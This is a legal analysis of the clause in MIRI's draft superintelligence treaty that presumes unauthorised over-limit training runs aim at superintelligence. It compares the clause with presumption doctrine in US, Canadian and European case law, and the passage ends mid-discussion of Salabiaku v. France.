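# Presuming Dangerous Intent from Prohibited AI Development in International Law

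## Intent, proof and presumptions in law

A presumption is a legal rule that links two facts. Once someone proves the first, the basic fact, a court or other decision-maker treats the second, the presumed fact, as established, at least until someone shows otherwise. In the textbook example, if a sender proves that they correctly addressed and mailed a letter, the court presumes it arrived and requires no direct evidence of delivery.

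Legislatures and courts also use presumptions to establish what a person was trying to do, which is hard to observe. A published draft treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would apply that technique to arms control. Its parties would assume that anyone who trains an AI system without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is trying to create superintelligence. No such treaty is in force. Whether one should contain such a presumption depends a good deal on its type, because lawyers use the word "presumption" for everything from a hint to a flat prohibition. The terms for distinguishing these types come from domestic law. Most of the law discussed below is American, since U.S. courts have had to distinguish them case by case.

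The draft limits training compute, which is the number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), that computers carry out to produce an AI model from data. Training compute is convenient to limit by law because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because an outsider can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

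### What counts as intending something

Suppose a firm trains a model well above a legal limit because it wants to sell a better chatbot. Its managers know that the model may be dangerous. Did the firm intend to create something dangerous?

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute issued in 1962, defines four states of mind. A person causes a result purposely when it is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that it is practically certain. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent person should have noticed such a risk but did not.

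The chatbot firm purposely trained a model of that size. Under the Code, it does not matter whether the managers knew about the limit, since ignorance of the law is generally no defence. The firm does not create a danger purposely, because it does not want a dangerous model, or knowingly, because "may be dangerous" falls well short of practical certainty. It could still be reckless, provided that the risk is substantial and selling chatbots does not justify it. If the managers never thought of the danger, they could be accused of negligence at most.

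Two refinements in the Code matter for AI. First, a person knows an existing fact if aware of a high probability that it is so, unless the person actually believes the opposite. A firm that has finished a model and seen alarming test results can therefore "know" that the model has a dangerous ability on much less than practical certainty. Second, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law was meant to prevent. A developer that means to build superintelligence only if it can do so safely will say that its condition removes the harm, but someone who thinks that nobody can judge safety in advance will say that the condition is meaningless.

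Motive is the reason behind the purpose. The firm's motive is profit. Another developer's might be curing disease, but if that developer consciously aims at superintelligence as the means, superintelligence is still its purpose. Motive does count as evidence of purpose. The jury instruction at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), a Georgia murder case, allowed jurors to find criminal intention from "words, conduct, demeanor, motive" and the other circumstances of the act. A plausible commercial reason for a large training run is therefore some evidence that a firm was not pursuing superintelligence.

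Aiming to create superintelligence counts as purpose, the highest level on the Code's scale. The chatbot firm is at worst reckless, so a presumption that caught it would raise it two levels, from recklessness to purpose.

### Burdens and standards

*The Tension between In re Winship and the Use of Presumptions* (Burke, 1987) distinguishes two duties covered by the phrase "burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence on a point that the decision-maker has to consider it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the decision-maker remains unsure. The chatbot firm might well meet the burden of production with a product plan and a credible witness but still fail to meet the burden of persuasion.

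The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. In U.S. civil cases it is usually preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, as the Supreme Court restated in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). A stricter standard, clear and convincing evidence, applies only where a statute or the Constitution requires it and in a few other situations. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every element of the crime. In *Francis v. Franklin*, the Court justified this standard with Justice Harlan's view that convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go free.

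Shifting the burden of persuasion from the accuser to the firm can change many outcomes or hardly any, depending on the standard of proof. Suppose a decision-maker has heard all the evidence and sees a 70% chance that the firm was aiming at superintelligence. If the accuser must prove that aim beyond a reasonable doubt, and we take that to mean about 95% (courts do not fix a number), the firm wins. If the firm must instead show that it more likely than not had no such aim, it loses. The same change reverses the outcome of every case between 50% and 95%. But if the standard was already more likely than not, shifting the burden changes the outcome only when the chance is exactly 50%.

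In *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), a securities fraud case, shareholders relied on a presumption that investors rely on a share's market price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that, to defeat this presumption, Goldman had to prove that its alleged misstatements had not affected the price. Merely producing some evidence was not enough, because almost any defendant can do so and the presumption would then be worthless in nearly every case. The Court added that this burden of proof would decide only the rare case in which the evidence is perfectly balanced.

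Those two remarks can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, if the evidence is rarely balanced when both sides have extensive records but often balanced when neither side knows much. Litigation over a bank's share price is the first kind of dispute. An argument between governments about what happened inside a closed data centre could easily be the second, and the burden of persuasion would then often decide the outcome.

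### Five devices, from weakest to strongest

The table takes an unauthorised training run above a limit as the basic fact and an aim to create superintelligence as the presumed fact.

| Device | What the accuser proves | What the accused may answer | Who loses if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted inference | The run, and that the aim really does follow from it | Anything, or nothing at all | The accuser |
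| Rebuttable presumption, burden of production | The run; also the aim, once the accused has produced evidence against it | Some real evidence of a different aim | The accuser, if the accused has produced evidence; otherwise the accused |
| Rebuttable presumption, burden of persuasion | The run | Evidence strong enough to convince the decision-maker that the aim was different | The accused |
| Irrebuttable presumption | The run | Only that the run did not happen, was authorised or stayed below the limit | Doubt about the aim changes nothing; doubt about the run defeats the accuser |
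| Strict liability | The run | The same, plus any defence that the rule itself allows | The aim is not in issue; doubt about the run defeats the accuser |

A permitted inference adds little to ordinary reasoning. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), a case about guns found in a car, the U.S. Supreme Court said that such an inference allows a conclusion without requiring it and places no burden of any kind on the defendant. An inspector who learned of the chatbot firm's run could conclude that the firm wanted superintelligence, but would not have to. Burke points out, however, that when a judge tells jurors they may draw an inference, they may give the underlying facts more weight than they otherwise would, and that the instruction states a permissible result without giving any reason for reaching it.

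With a rebuttable presumption, the inspector must reach the conclusion unless the firm responds, and the two versions differ in how strong the response must be. American civil law has both. Under the federal *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party facing a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion does not shift. Under the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (2014), that party must prove that the presumed fact is more probably false than true. If the chatbot firm hands over its sales forecasts and customer contracts, that is probably enough under the federal version to require the accuser to prove the aim, with the size of the run still available as one piece of evidence. The firm would have more difficulty under North Dakota's version, because a single training run can serve both a chatbot business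 and a superintelligence project, and sales forecasts do not rule out the second.

So a treaty that merely called its presumption "rebuttable" would leave open the important question of what it takes to rebut it. Canadian law draws finer distinctions still. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada distinguished presumptions that an accused can defeat by raising a reasonable doubt, by bringing enough evidence to put the presumed fact in question, or by disproving that fact on the balance of probabilities. The court struck down the statutory presumption at issue, which was of the third and harshest kind. It too derived intent from conduct, treating anyone who possessed narcotics as intending to traffic in them unless they proved otherwise.

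### Why an irrebuttable presumption is a change in the rule

Under an irrebuttable presumption, the sales forecasts are irrelevant, and the firm can only dispute the FLOP count or produce a permit. The word "presumption" is then misleading, because nobody determines the firm's aim.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a conclusive presumption in *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), a paternity case. California law conclusively presumed that a child born to a married woman living with her husband was the husband's, unless he was impotent or sterile. Only the spouses could contest this with blood tests, and only within two years of the birth. Blood tests showed a 98.07% probability that Michael H. was the father of a girl whose mother was married to another man. He complained that California had denied him a hearing to prove his paternity.

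Justice Scalia, in a plurality opinion, answered that Michael had misunderstood the statute. Although phrased as a presumption, it made biological fatherhood irrelevant, with limited exceptions, when a child was born into an existing marriage. A rule that the husband is irrebuttably the father has the same effect as a rule that the lover "shall not be recognized as the legal father". A hearing would have been pointless, because the fact that Michael wanted to prove had no legal consequence. Scalia concluded that such a rule should be challenged on how well its category fits the policy behind it, rather than on whether the procedure is fair.

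The same substitution works for AI. "Whoever trains above the limit without permission is conclusively presumed to be seeking superintelligence" has the same practical effect as "whoever trains above the limit without permission faces the consequences set for seeking superintelligence". Anyone who defends the first sentence should be willing to defend the second, which is a claim about where to draw a line and how severely to treat people who cross it. Evidence about what such people usually want is relevant to that claim, but it no longer settles any particular case.

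Strict liability reaches the same result openly, by leaving the state of mind out of the rule. An irrebuttable presumption instead puts on record that the accused had a purpose they may not have had, which is a serious thing to say about someone. When other provisions attach heavier consequences to the purpose than to the breach, the presumption also exposes the accused to the heavier ones. The Model Penal Code, by contrast, allows strict liability mainly for minor offences and lowers the grade of other offences when a conviction rests on it.

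### Reasons for presuming

The simplest reason for a legal presumption is that the presumed fact is probably true. Most properly posted letters arrive, so proving each delivery would waste time. This reason is weaker for AI than it first looks, because a large training run has an obvious innocent explanation, which is that large models sell. But a secret run after a worldwide ban is not an ordinary commercial run, and its secrecy may be better evidence of the aim than its FLOP count. The strength of the inference depends on which basic facts the drafters choose to trigger the presumption.

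Access to evidence is a better reason here. The firm has its own research plans, internal messages and staff, while a foreign government has satellite pictures and perhaps some chip sales records. It seems fair to ask the party that holds the documents to produce them, as long as disclosure wouldn't ruin it. This supports a burden of production but not obviously a burden of persuasion, since a firm can open all its files and still be unable to prove that it never had a particular intent.

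Another argument for presuming intent is that it is hard to prove. Burke notes that presumptions in criminal cases typically arise because prosecutors have trouble proving some element, most often the mental one. Counting chips is easier than proving intent, and an enforcement system that required proof of intent might never enforce anything. The objection is that the definition included the mental element for a reason, and difficulty in proving intent does not mean it was present.

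Harlan's ranking, with wrongful conviction far worse than wrongful acquittal, suits a murder trial. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will reverse that ranking, and on their premises they are right to. But making proof easier also does harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence* describe a proposal by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow to set the evidence threshold by its effects on behaviour. A lower threshold deters more wrongdoing but also more lawful activity, and the best threshold balances the two. Allen and Stein have criticised the proposal on practical and conceptual grounds. Even so, it accounts for a harm that Harlan's comparison omits, in this case the loss of lawful research that people avoid because a presumption might cover it.

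### A state's breach and a person's guilt

Nearly all of this doctrine developed in cases between individuals and their own government. Franklin, the defendant in the Georgia case, had been sentenced to death, and much of the courts' suspicion of presumptions comes from how much such defendants can lose.

A state that breaks a treaty incurs state responsibility. It must stop the breach and make reparation for the injury, and the states it has wronged may take limited countermeasures. These consequences do not amount to a criminal conviction and generally require no separate proof of fault. Criminal guilt, by contrast, attaches to an individual, normally depends on that person's state of mind, and can lead to prison. The presumption of innocence protects people on trial, so a government accused of breaking a treaty cannot simply invoke it, though it may have other grounds for demanding good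 evidence.

A private company's training run, such as the chatbot firm's, is not automatically an act of the state where the company is based. The state may have broken the treaty by failing to prevent the run, but this can happen through lax regulation even if no one in the government wants superintelligence. The firm's engineers may separately have committed a crime under national law. A clause that presumes an aim has to specify whether that aim is the engineers', the firm's or the government's, because evidence that the engineers wanted superintelligence is not by itself evidence that their government did.

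## The clause in the draft superintelligence treaty and what it sets off

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out fifteen articles with commentary, as an example of what the United States and China might sign and other countries might then join. A sister version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law" and leave the real drafting to experts, so some of its gaps are probably oversights. The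 gaps still matter because negotiators who copied the clause would copy them too.

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop, deploy or "seek to develop" superintelligence, and not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The presumption comes next, in Article II(2)(a). AI development that violates "the limits described in Article IV" and that the treaty's technical body has not explicitly authorised "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Both versions have the same wording except for the name of the technical body.

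Together, the clause and the definition would treat the developer as trying to build a machine capable of exterminating humanity, though not as wanting it to do so.

### Which training runs trigger the clause

The clause applies only when both conditions hold. Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, without approval, so a hobbyist's small model is not "explicitly authorized" and only the second condition excludes it from the clause. The first condition protects training allowed as an exception. The Coalition Technical Body, which administers the agreement, may allow training for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

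A training run above 10^24 FLOP without such an exception clearly triggers the clause, as does a post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training usually means further training of a finished model, but the draft also includes any training of a model that predates the agreement. A firm that used 2×10^23 FLOP to adapt an old open model would therefore trigger the clause, although training a new model with the same amount of compute would only have needed approval.

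The text is ambiguous about training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The state must report such a run in advance, with all the code and data and an estimate of the FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve it in writing. If a university lab trains a model with 5×10^22 FLOP without seeking approval, the run breaches Article IV, but it is unclear whether it violates "the limits".

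On a narrow reading it does not, because a limit is a cap on quantity and the lab stayed under the cap. Article XIII supports this reading by providing for tests of models from "declared training" that is "within the limits of Article IV". "Declared" would be redundant if staying within the limits already included declaring the run. On a wide reading, every requirement in Article IV is a limit. That would explain why the clause mentions authorisation, which is exceptional above 10^24 FLOP but routine in the middle band. The narrow reading fits the wording slightly better, though the wide one is in keeping with the drafters' general caution.

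The difference is large in practice. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and write that models of this scale have so far appeared innocuous. On the wide reading, the treaty would treat a lab that ran its cluster for eight days without permission as trying to build superintelligence, which would nearly always be false. If negotiators mean the Strict Threshold, they should name it in the clause.

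The rules on training methods raise a similar problem. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the Technical Body's whitelist. Suppose the lab gets its approval and then switches to an unlisted optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The lab has broken an Article IV rule, but a list of methods is hardly a "limit", and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers the altered run. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues treat novel methods in a training run as evidence of restricted research. This ordinary inference from a fact to its likely cause is much safer than an inference to superintelligence.

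The If Anyone Builds It version has no whitelist, but a developer gets approval by default if the agency does not respond to a report within 30 days or ask for more time. Default approval is not explicit authorisation, so the developer still meets the first condition of the clause. The developer falls outside the clause only because a run with default approval does not violate Article IV.

Neither version requires that the developer knew the run was over the limit. A team that planned for 9×10^23 FLOP and overshot to 1.1×10^24 is in the same position as a team that hid its run from the start. The head of the Technical Body may also change the thresholds immediately, for thirty days, when waiting would pose a security risk, so a lawful run could be over the limit a day later. Hiding chips and doing banned research on better algorithms do not trigger the clause, though either would often be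 better evidence of the aim than a FLOP count.

### An undeclared run of 3×10^24 FLOP

Suppose the chatbot firm trains a model with 3×10^24 FLOP and declares nothing. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used this much compute to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. On their assumptions about chip speed and prices, about 390 H100s, costing around $12 million, could do the training in three months. They think investigators could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips easily, but are unsure about one with 1,000. Other governments might therefore miss the firm's cluster, or suspect it exists without being certain.

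The firm's home state has breached Article IV, which required it to report any run above 10^22 FLOP by anyone in its jurisdiction before the run began, with no exception for runs it did not know about. If it knew and did nothing, it also broke its promise not to permit runs above 10^24 FLOP. Article V required it to have the cluster in a declared facility. For any violation, the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The firm's reasons don't affect whether the state is in breach or what the Council can do, so the presumption adds almost nothing here.

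Article XII, by contrast, authorises Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is engaged, or is about to engage, in "activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI", provided that these activities breach at least one of six articles, including Article IV. A breach alone is not enough, because the activities must also be aimed at developing or deploying ASI.

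Without the presumption, an accusing government would need evidence of both the training run and its aim. Satellite pictures and chip sales records might reveal the run, but showing the aim would take something like research plans, intercepted messages or a defector. Under the presumption, evidence of the run is enough to establish both, so the clause removes one of the main conditions for using force.

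Article XII appears to depend on the aim of the activity. The paragraph that grants the authority uses the words "aimed at", and a later one strictly limits Protective Actions to preventing the development or deployment of superintelligence. The opening paragraph could suggest that the aim matters less, because it also names "Dangerous AI Activities", a term that includes steps well short of superintelligence, as a threat that may require drastic action. But if the aim did not matter, the drafters would have had little reason to supply one.

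The clause applies only to development that "is in violation" of the treaty's limits, so an accused state could point out that it does not cover a training run that has not started. A government that wanted to strike before an expected run would have to show by other means that the run was imminent and that its purpose was superintelligence.

### What the text leaves open

"Shall be assumed" is mandatory, so the clause is stronger than a permitted inference. It is unclear whether the accused may rebut the presumption, because the draft neither provides a way to do so nor forbids it. The clause's place among the definitions suggests that the presumption is irrebuttable, since a definition fixes what words mean "for the purposes of this Agreement" and evidence about a firm's plans cannot refute it. On that reading, the clause is in substance a rule that training above the limit exposes the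 trainer to Protective Actions.

On the other hand, Article XI gives an accused state time to provide "clarification", most obviously about what the run was for, and it would be strange to invite an explanation and then ignore it. The state could still use the time to deny that the run took place. The choice of "assumed" rather than "presumed" here probably means little, because the drafters were not writing as treaty lawyers, although they did give chip sales between parties a "presumption of approval".

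The draft sets no standard of proof for the aim. The only standard in Article XII is "credible evidence", which the draft does not define. It sounds lower than "more likely than not", since one well-placed source can be credible and still be wrong. If rebuttal is possible, the firm and its government cannot tell from the text how convincing their answer has to be. It is a bad idea to combine a weak test for the run with an automatic conclusion about its purpose when the consequence may be an airstrike.

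The draft also does not specify whose aim is presumed. Grammatically, the aim belongs to the "AI development", but an activity has only the aims of the people engaged in it. This makes little practical difference under Article XII, which covers any "State or other actor". The firm's presumed aim is enough, and the missiles would hit the state's territory whatever its government had wanted. The question matters more under Article I, because if the firm's presumed aim counts as the state's, a government that failed to notice a data centre would be treated as having sought superintelligence, in breach of the treaty's central promise.

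States outside the treaty are worse off. Article XII also applies to them, including states that have withdrawn, and nothing limits the presumption to parties. Other countries could apply the clause to the training runs of a state that never joined, even though that state never accepted the limits and has no inspectors to ask for approval. That state also couldn't use the dispute procedure, which covers only complaints between parties.

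### Thirty-six hours and five days

Under Article XI, a party with a concern notifies the other party and informs the head of the Technical Body and the Executive Council. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for clarification. They chose a shorter limit because digital developments move fast, and they think even five days may be too long.

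If the answer does not satisfy the accuser, it can ask the Council for help. The Council may have the Technical Body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours for such an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose the measures already described or recommend Protective Actions. In this version the Council acts by consensus, so either power could block a finding against itself. The book's version has a fifteen-member Council that decides most matters by majority.

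The accuser does not have to finish this procedure before it acts. Except in emergencies, Article XII requires it to take gentler steps first, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. These examples do not include asking the accused for an explanation. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough for parties to wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

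Whether there is time to wait depends on the size of the cluster. With 390 chips, five days is about a twentieth of the run. With 100,000 chips, on the same assumptions about speed, the whole run takes under nine hours, so the firm could finish long before its government had to acknowledge the complaint. But a data centre that large is very hard to hide. A government is most likely to miss slow secret runs, which generally leave time for questions. The exception is a slow run discovered in its last week, since a finished model is easy to copy and move.

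### The drafters' reasons and safeguards

Scher and colleagues explain at length why they wrote Article XII but give no reason for the presumption. Their commentary on Article II covers the definitions of AI and computing capacity. The MIRI summary does not mention the clause either.

One can piece together a rationale from the rest of the paper. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they use FLOP as a proxy. They also write that the agreement must prevent people from creating superintelligence by accident, because nobody knows where the point of no return is. These are serious reasons to stop the chatbot firm's run, but they have nothing to do with the firm's aim, since someone who builds superintelligence by accident was not trying to build it.

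The drafters fear dangerous runs whatever their purpose, but they wrote Article XII for runs carried out with dangerous intent. The presumption hides this mismatch by attributing that intent to the developer of every run above the Strict Threshold. The drafters could instead have authorised Protective Actions against any run above the threshold, whatever the developer's intent. That would have been more direct, and negotiators would have had to discuss whether a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's can justify a military strike.

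Scher and colleagues defend Article XII by noting that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit. They state it openly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences. Stating it also allowed them to add restrictions. The MIRI summary adds that states that understand the danger may attack AI projects anyway, and that the agreement is meant to prevent this by offering alternatives such as verification and dispute resolution.

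Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The acting state must minimise harm to civilians wherever practical, may not use the action to seize territory or change a regime, and must stop once the threat has gone. It must also publish its protective purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards.

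Most of these rules control how a state attacks, and they would do little to protect a firm that never wanted superintelligence. The published statement must identify the targeted activities and assets, but it need not contain any evidence of an aim to build superintelligence. The necessity test could protect the firm better. If the firm is training a chatbot and has offered to stop and admit inspectors, bombing the site is hard to call necessary, whatever the clause assumes about its purpose. An accused state's best argument under the draft may therefore be that force is unnecessary, since this doesn't require it to prove anything about intent. But the Council's review takes place after the strike, so an argument first made there comes too late to prevent it.

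### Researchers and crimes against humanity

Article IX requires each state to penalise restricted research severely enough to deter it. In a footnote to that article, Scher and colleagues suggest that states explore extending crimes against humanity to any researcher who "deliberately seeks" superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The book's version has the same footnote.

The presumption could not by itself turn an engineer at the chatbot firm into such a criminal. It applies only "for the purposes of this Agreement", while the offence would be part of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, or of national law. The footnote also concerns the intent of a person who "deliberately seeks" superintelligence, whereas the clause assigns an aim only to a project. Finally, the footnote belongs to the rules on research, and restricted research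 does not trigger the clause.

A legislature that had to implement the treaty might well copy all its definitions, including the one that contains the presumption. An engineer who maintained the cooling system for an over-limit run could then face a charge whose main element the statute already presumed. The words "at the expense of the people of Earth" would offer little protection, because the treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could destroy humanity. If states ever take up the footnote's suggestion, they should expressly exclude the presumption from the new offence.

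### A compute cap without the presumption

An earlier draft by the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, also caps training at 10^24 FLOP and regulates it from 10^21, a lower starting point than MIRI's. A separate paragraph bans the development of human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of FLOP count. The draft has no clause linking this ban to the compute limits, and it does not authorise force.

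Under this draft, the chatbot firm's run would breach the cap, and the question of intent would normally end there. If a state suspected the firm of trying to build superintelligence, it would have to report the suspicion to the UN Security Council and investigate credible threats. States would handle disputes with each other through negotiation or other peaceful means. If the suspicion were mistaken, the firm would probably face an unpleasant investigation, so the treaty can let states act on suspicion without presuming dangerous intent.

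Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty has weaker enforcement than MIRI's draft. It leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations, and the United States and China can each veto action in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues would say that such a treaty cannot deter a determined state, and they may be right. Still, the comparison shows that a FLOP limit works without a presumption of intent. MIRI's draft needed the presumption because it allows the use of force based on the purpose of AI development.

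### The state of negotiations in late 2026

No government had proposed anything like either draft by early December 2026. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump prefers that term for AI in general. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency, refers simply to artificial intelligence. A treaty between these two governments would need to define "superintelligence" carefully, because if the word meant AI in general, as the White House uses it, anyone training a model would be trying to build superintelligence.

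Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that their countries would share testing methods through the dialogue while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China jointly controlling those chips. MIRI's paper outlines a six-stage path to superintelligence, with communication channels in the second stage and negotiations over training limits in the third.

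Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Speaking at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he also called for credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The article doesn't mention a cap on training.

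## How criminal law limits presumptions of intent

A treaty binds governments, which would mostly have to enforce a training limit by prosecuting people. Suppose a legislature makes it a crime to pursue superintelligence and copies MIRI's clause into the statute. Prosecutors charge the chief executive of the chatbot firm. They prove the unauthorised run of 3×10^24 FLOP but offer no evidence about its purpose, because the clause creates a presumption that the purpose was to pursue superintelligence.

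The defence would invoke the presumption of innocence, which requires the state to prove guilt and gives the accused the benefit of the doubt. In the United States, the treaty would not override this protection. Before *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the military had tried two women for killing their servicemen husbands at bases abroad, and the government cited agreements with the host countries to justify the trials. The Supreme Court ruled for the women, and a plurality wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits.

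Courts don't reject every presumption, though. They have upheld quite a few, including some about purpose.

### Does the presumed fact follow?

A 1938 federal statute barred people convicted of violent crimes from receiving guns that had crossed state lines. If such a person had a gun, the statute presumed that it had crossed a state line and that the person had received it after the ban began. In *Tot v. United States* (1943), prosecutors proved that Tot had a violent record and a pistol, and relied on the presumption for the other elements of the crime. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because a presumption needs a "rational connection", grounded in common experience, between the fact proved and the fact presumed. A man with a pistol may well have bought it locally or before the ban.

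The government had argued that Tot knew best where he got the gun. Justice Roberts replied that most defendants know more about the facts than the prosecution does, so by the same reasoning all of them could be made to come forward with evidence. He would give the argument weight only where the inference was already reasonable and requiring the defendant to explain would not cause unfairness or hardship.

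*Leary v. United States* (1969) made the test more exact. After Mexico refused entry to the psychologist Timothy Leary, American customs officers found marijuana in his car and on his daughter. Once possession was proved, a statute allowed jurors to convict him of dealing with marijuana he knew was illegally imported, unless he explained the possession to their satisfaction. The Court required "substantial assurance" that the presumed fact was more likely than not to follow from the proved one. After reviewing surveys, official reports and testimony about the marijuana trade, it found that most marijuana in the country probably came from Mexico. But it could not conclude that most people who possessed marijuana knew where theirs came from, so it struck down the presumption.

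Similarly, good evidence that large AI training runs are dangerous would not establish that the people conducting them are trying to build superintelligence.

*County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* shows why it matters whether a presumption is mandatory. Police stopped three men and a sixteen-year-old girl for speeding and saw two large loaded handguns in the girl's open handbag. Under New York law, a gun's presence in a car was presumptive evidence that everyone inside possessed it. The jury convicted all four, and the Supreme Court upheld the men's convictions by five votes to four. The trial judge had told jurors that they could ignore the presumption, so the majority asked only whether the inference was reasonable on these facts. The majority found it reasonable because the guns were too big for the bag and at least one was in plain view within the driver's reach.

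The majority would have judged a mandatory presumption much more strictly. A court assesses such a presumption in general, because jurors must follow it whatever the other evidence suggests. If the prosecution relies on the presumption alone, the basic fact must be enough to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

### Presuming the state of mind itself

In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the defendant admitted killing a woman, but his lawyer argued that a personality disorder and alcohol had kept him from doing so "purposely or knowingly", as the murder charge required. The judge told the jury that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The Supreme Court unanimously held the instruction unconstitutional because it could have relieved the state of having to prove intent, an element of the crime. Jurors might have thought that they had to find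 intent once they found a voluntary act, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it.

The judge in *Francis v. Franklin* had added that the presumption "may be rebutted". Franklin, an escaped prisoner with a gun, demanded a car at a stranger's front door. The man slammed the door, and the gun fired and killed him. Franklin said the shot was an accident, so intent was the only real issue. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the instruction was still invalid because a juror could have thought that Franklin had to prove he lacked intent. It left open whether a mandatory presumption would be acceptable if it shifted only the burden of production.

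MIRI's clause goes further than either instruction, because superintelligence is not an ordinary consequence of training a chatbot in the way that death is an ordinary consequence of shooting someone.

American legislatures can get around these cases by redefining the crime. *Patterson v. New York* (1977) concerned a New York law that defined murder as intentional killing and allowed a defendant to reduce it to manslaughter by proving extreme emotional disturbance. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the prosecution still had to prove everything in the definition of murder. By the same logic, Congress could make it a crime to knowingly train above the limit without permission, and allow a lower sentence for developers who prove a harmless purpose. The Court said that the Constitution limits such redefinition but did little to specify how.

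This rewards clever drafting to some extent, but legislators then have to openly set the punishment for the run itself.

### Canada, Britain and Strasbourg

Canadian police caught David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash. He said the oil was for his own use and the money came from a workers' compensation cheque. The statute presumed that he intended to traffic unless he proved otherwise, and the maximum sentence was life imprisonment. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that suppressing the drug trade was important enough to justify limiting a constitutional right. But the presumption applied to any amount, and the court thought it irrational to infer an intent to traffic from a tiny quantity.

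Two years later, the same court upheld a presumption of purpose. In *R. v. Whyte* (1988), police found a drunk man leaning over the steering wheel of a parked car with the key in the ignition. The law treated anyone in the driver's seat as having "care or control" of the car unless they proved that they had not got in to drive it. The court held that this infringed the presumption of innocence, since someone might be convicted despite a reasonable doubt, but that the danger of drunk driving justified the infringement. People who fear superintelligence would prefer *Whyte* to *Oakes* as a precedent, but they would have to show that their presumption is similarly narrow and that the fact that triggers it is as suspicious as a drunk person in the driver's seat.

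The European Court of Human Rights applies a looser test, set out in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). Salabiaku went to a Paris airport to collect what he said was a parcel of food from a relative in Zaire. He took an unclaimed trunk, despite a warning to leave it unless he was sure it was his, and customs officers found ten kilograms of cannabis inside. A parcel of food addressed to him later turned up in Brussels. The French appeal court acquitted him of importing drugs because of doubt about what he knew, but upheld his customs conviction under a rule that deemed anyone in possession of smuggled goods liable.

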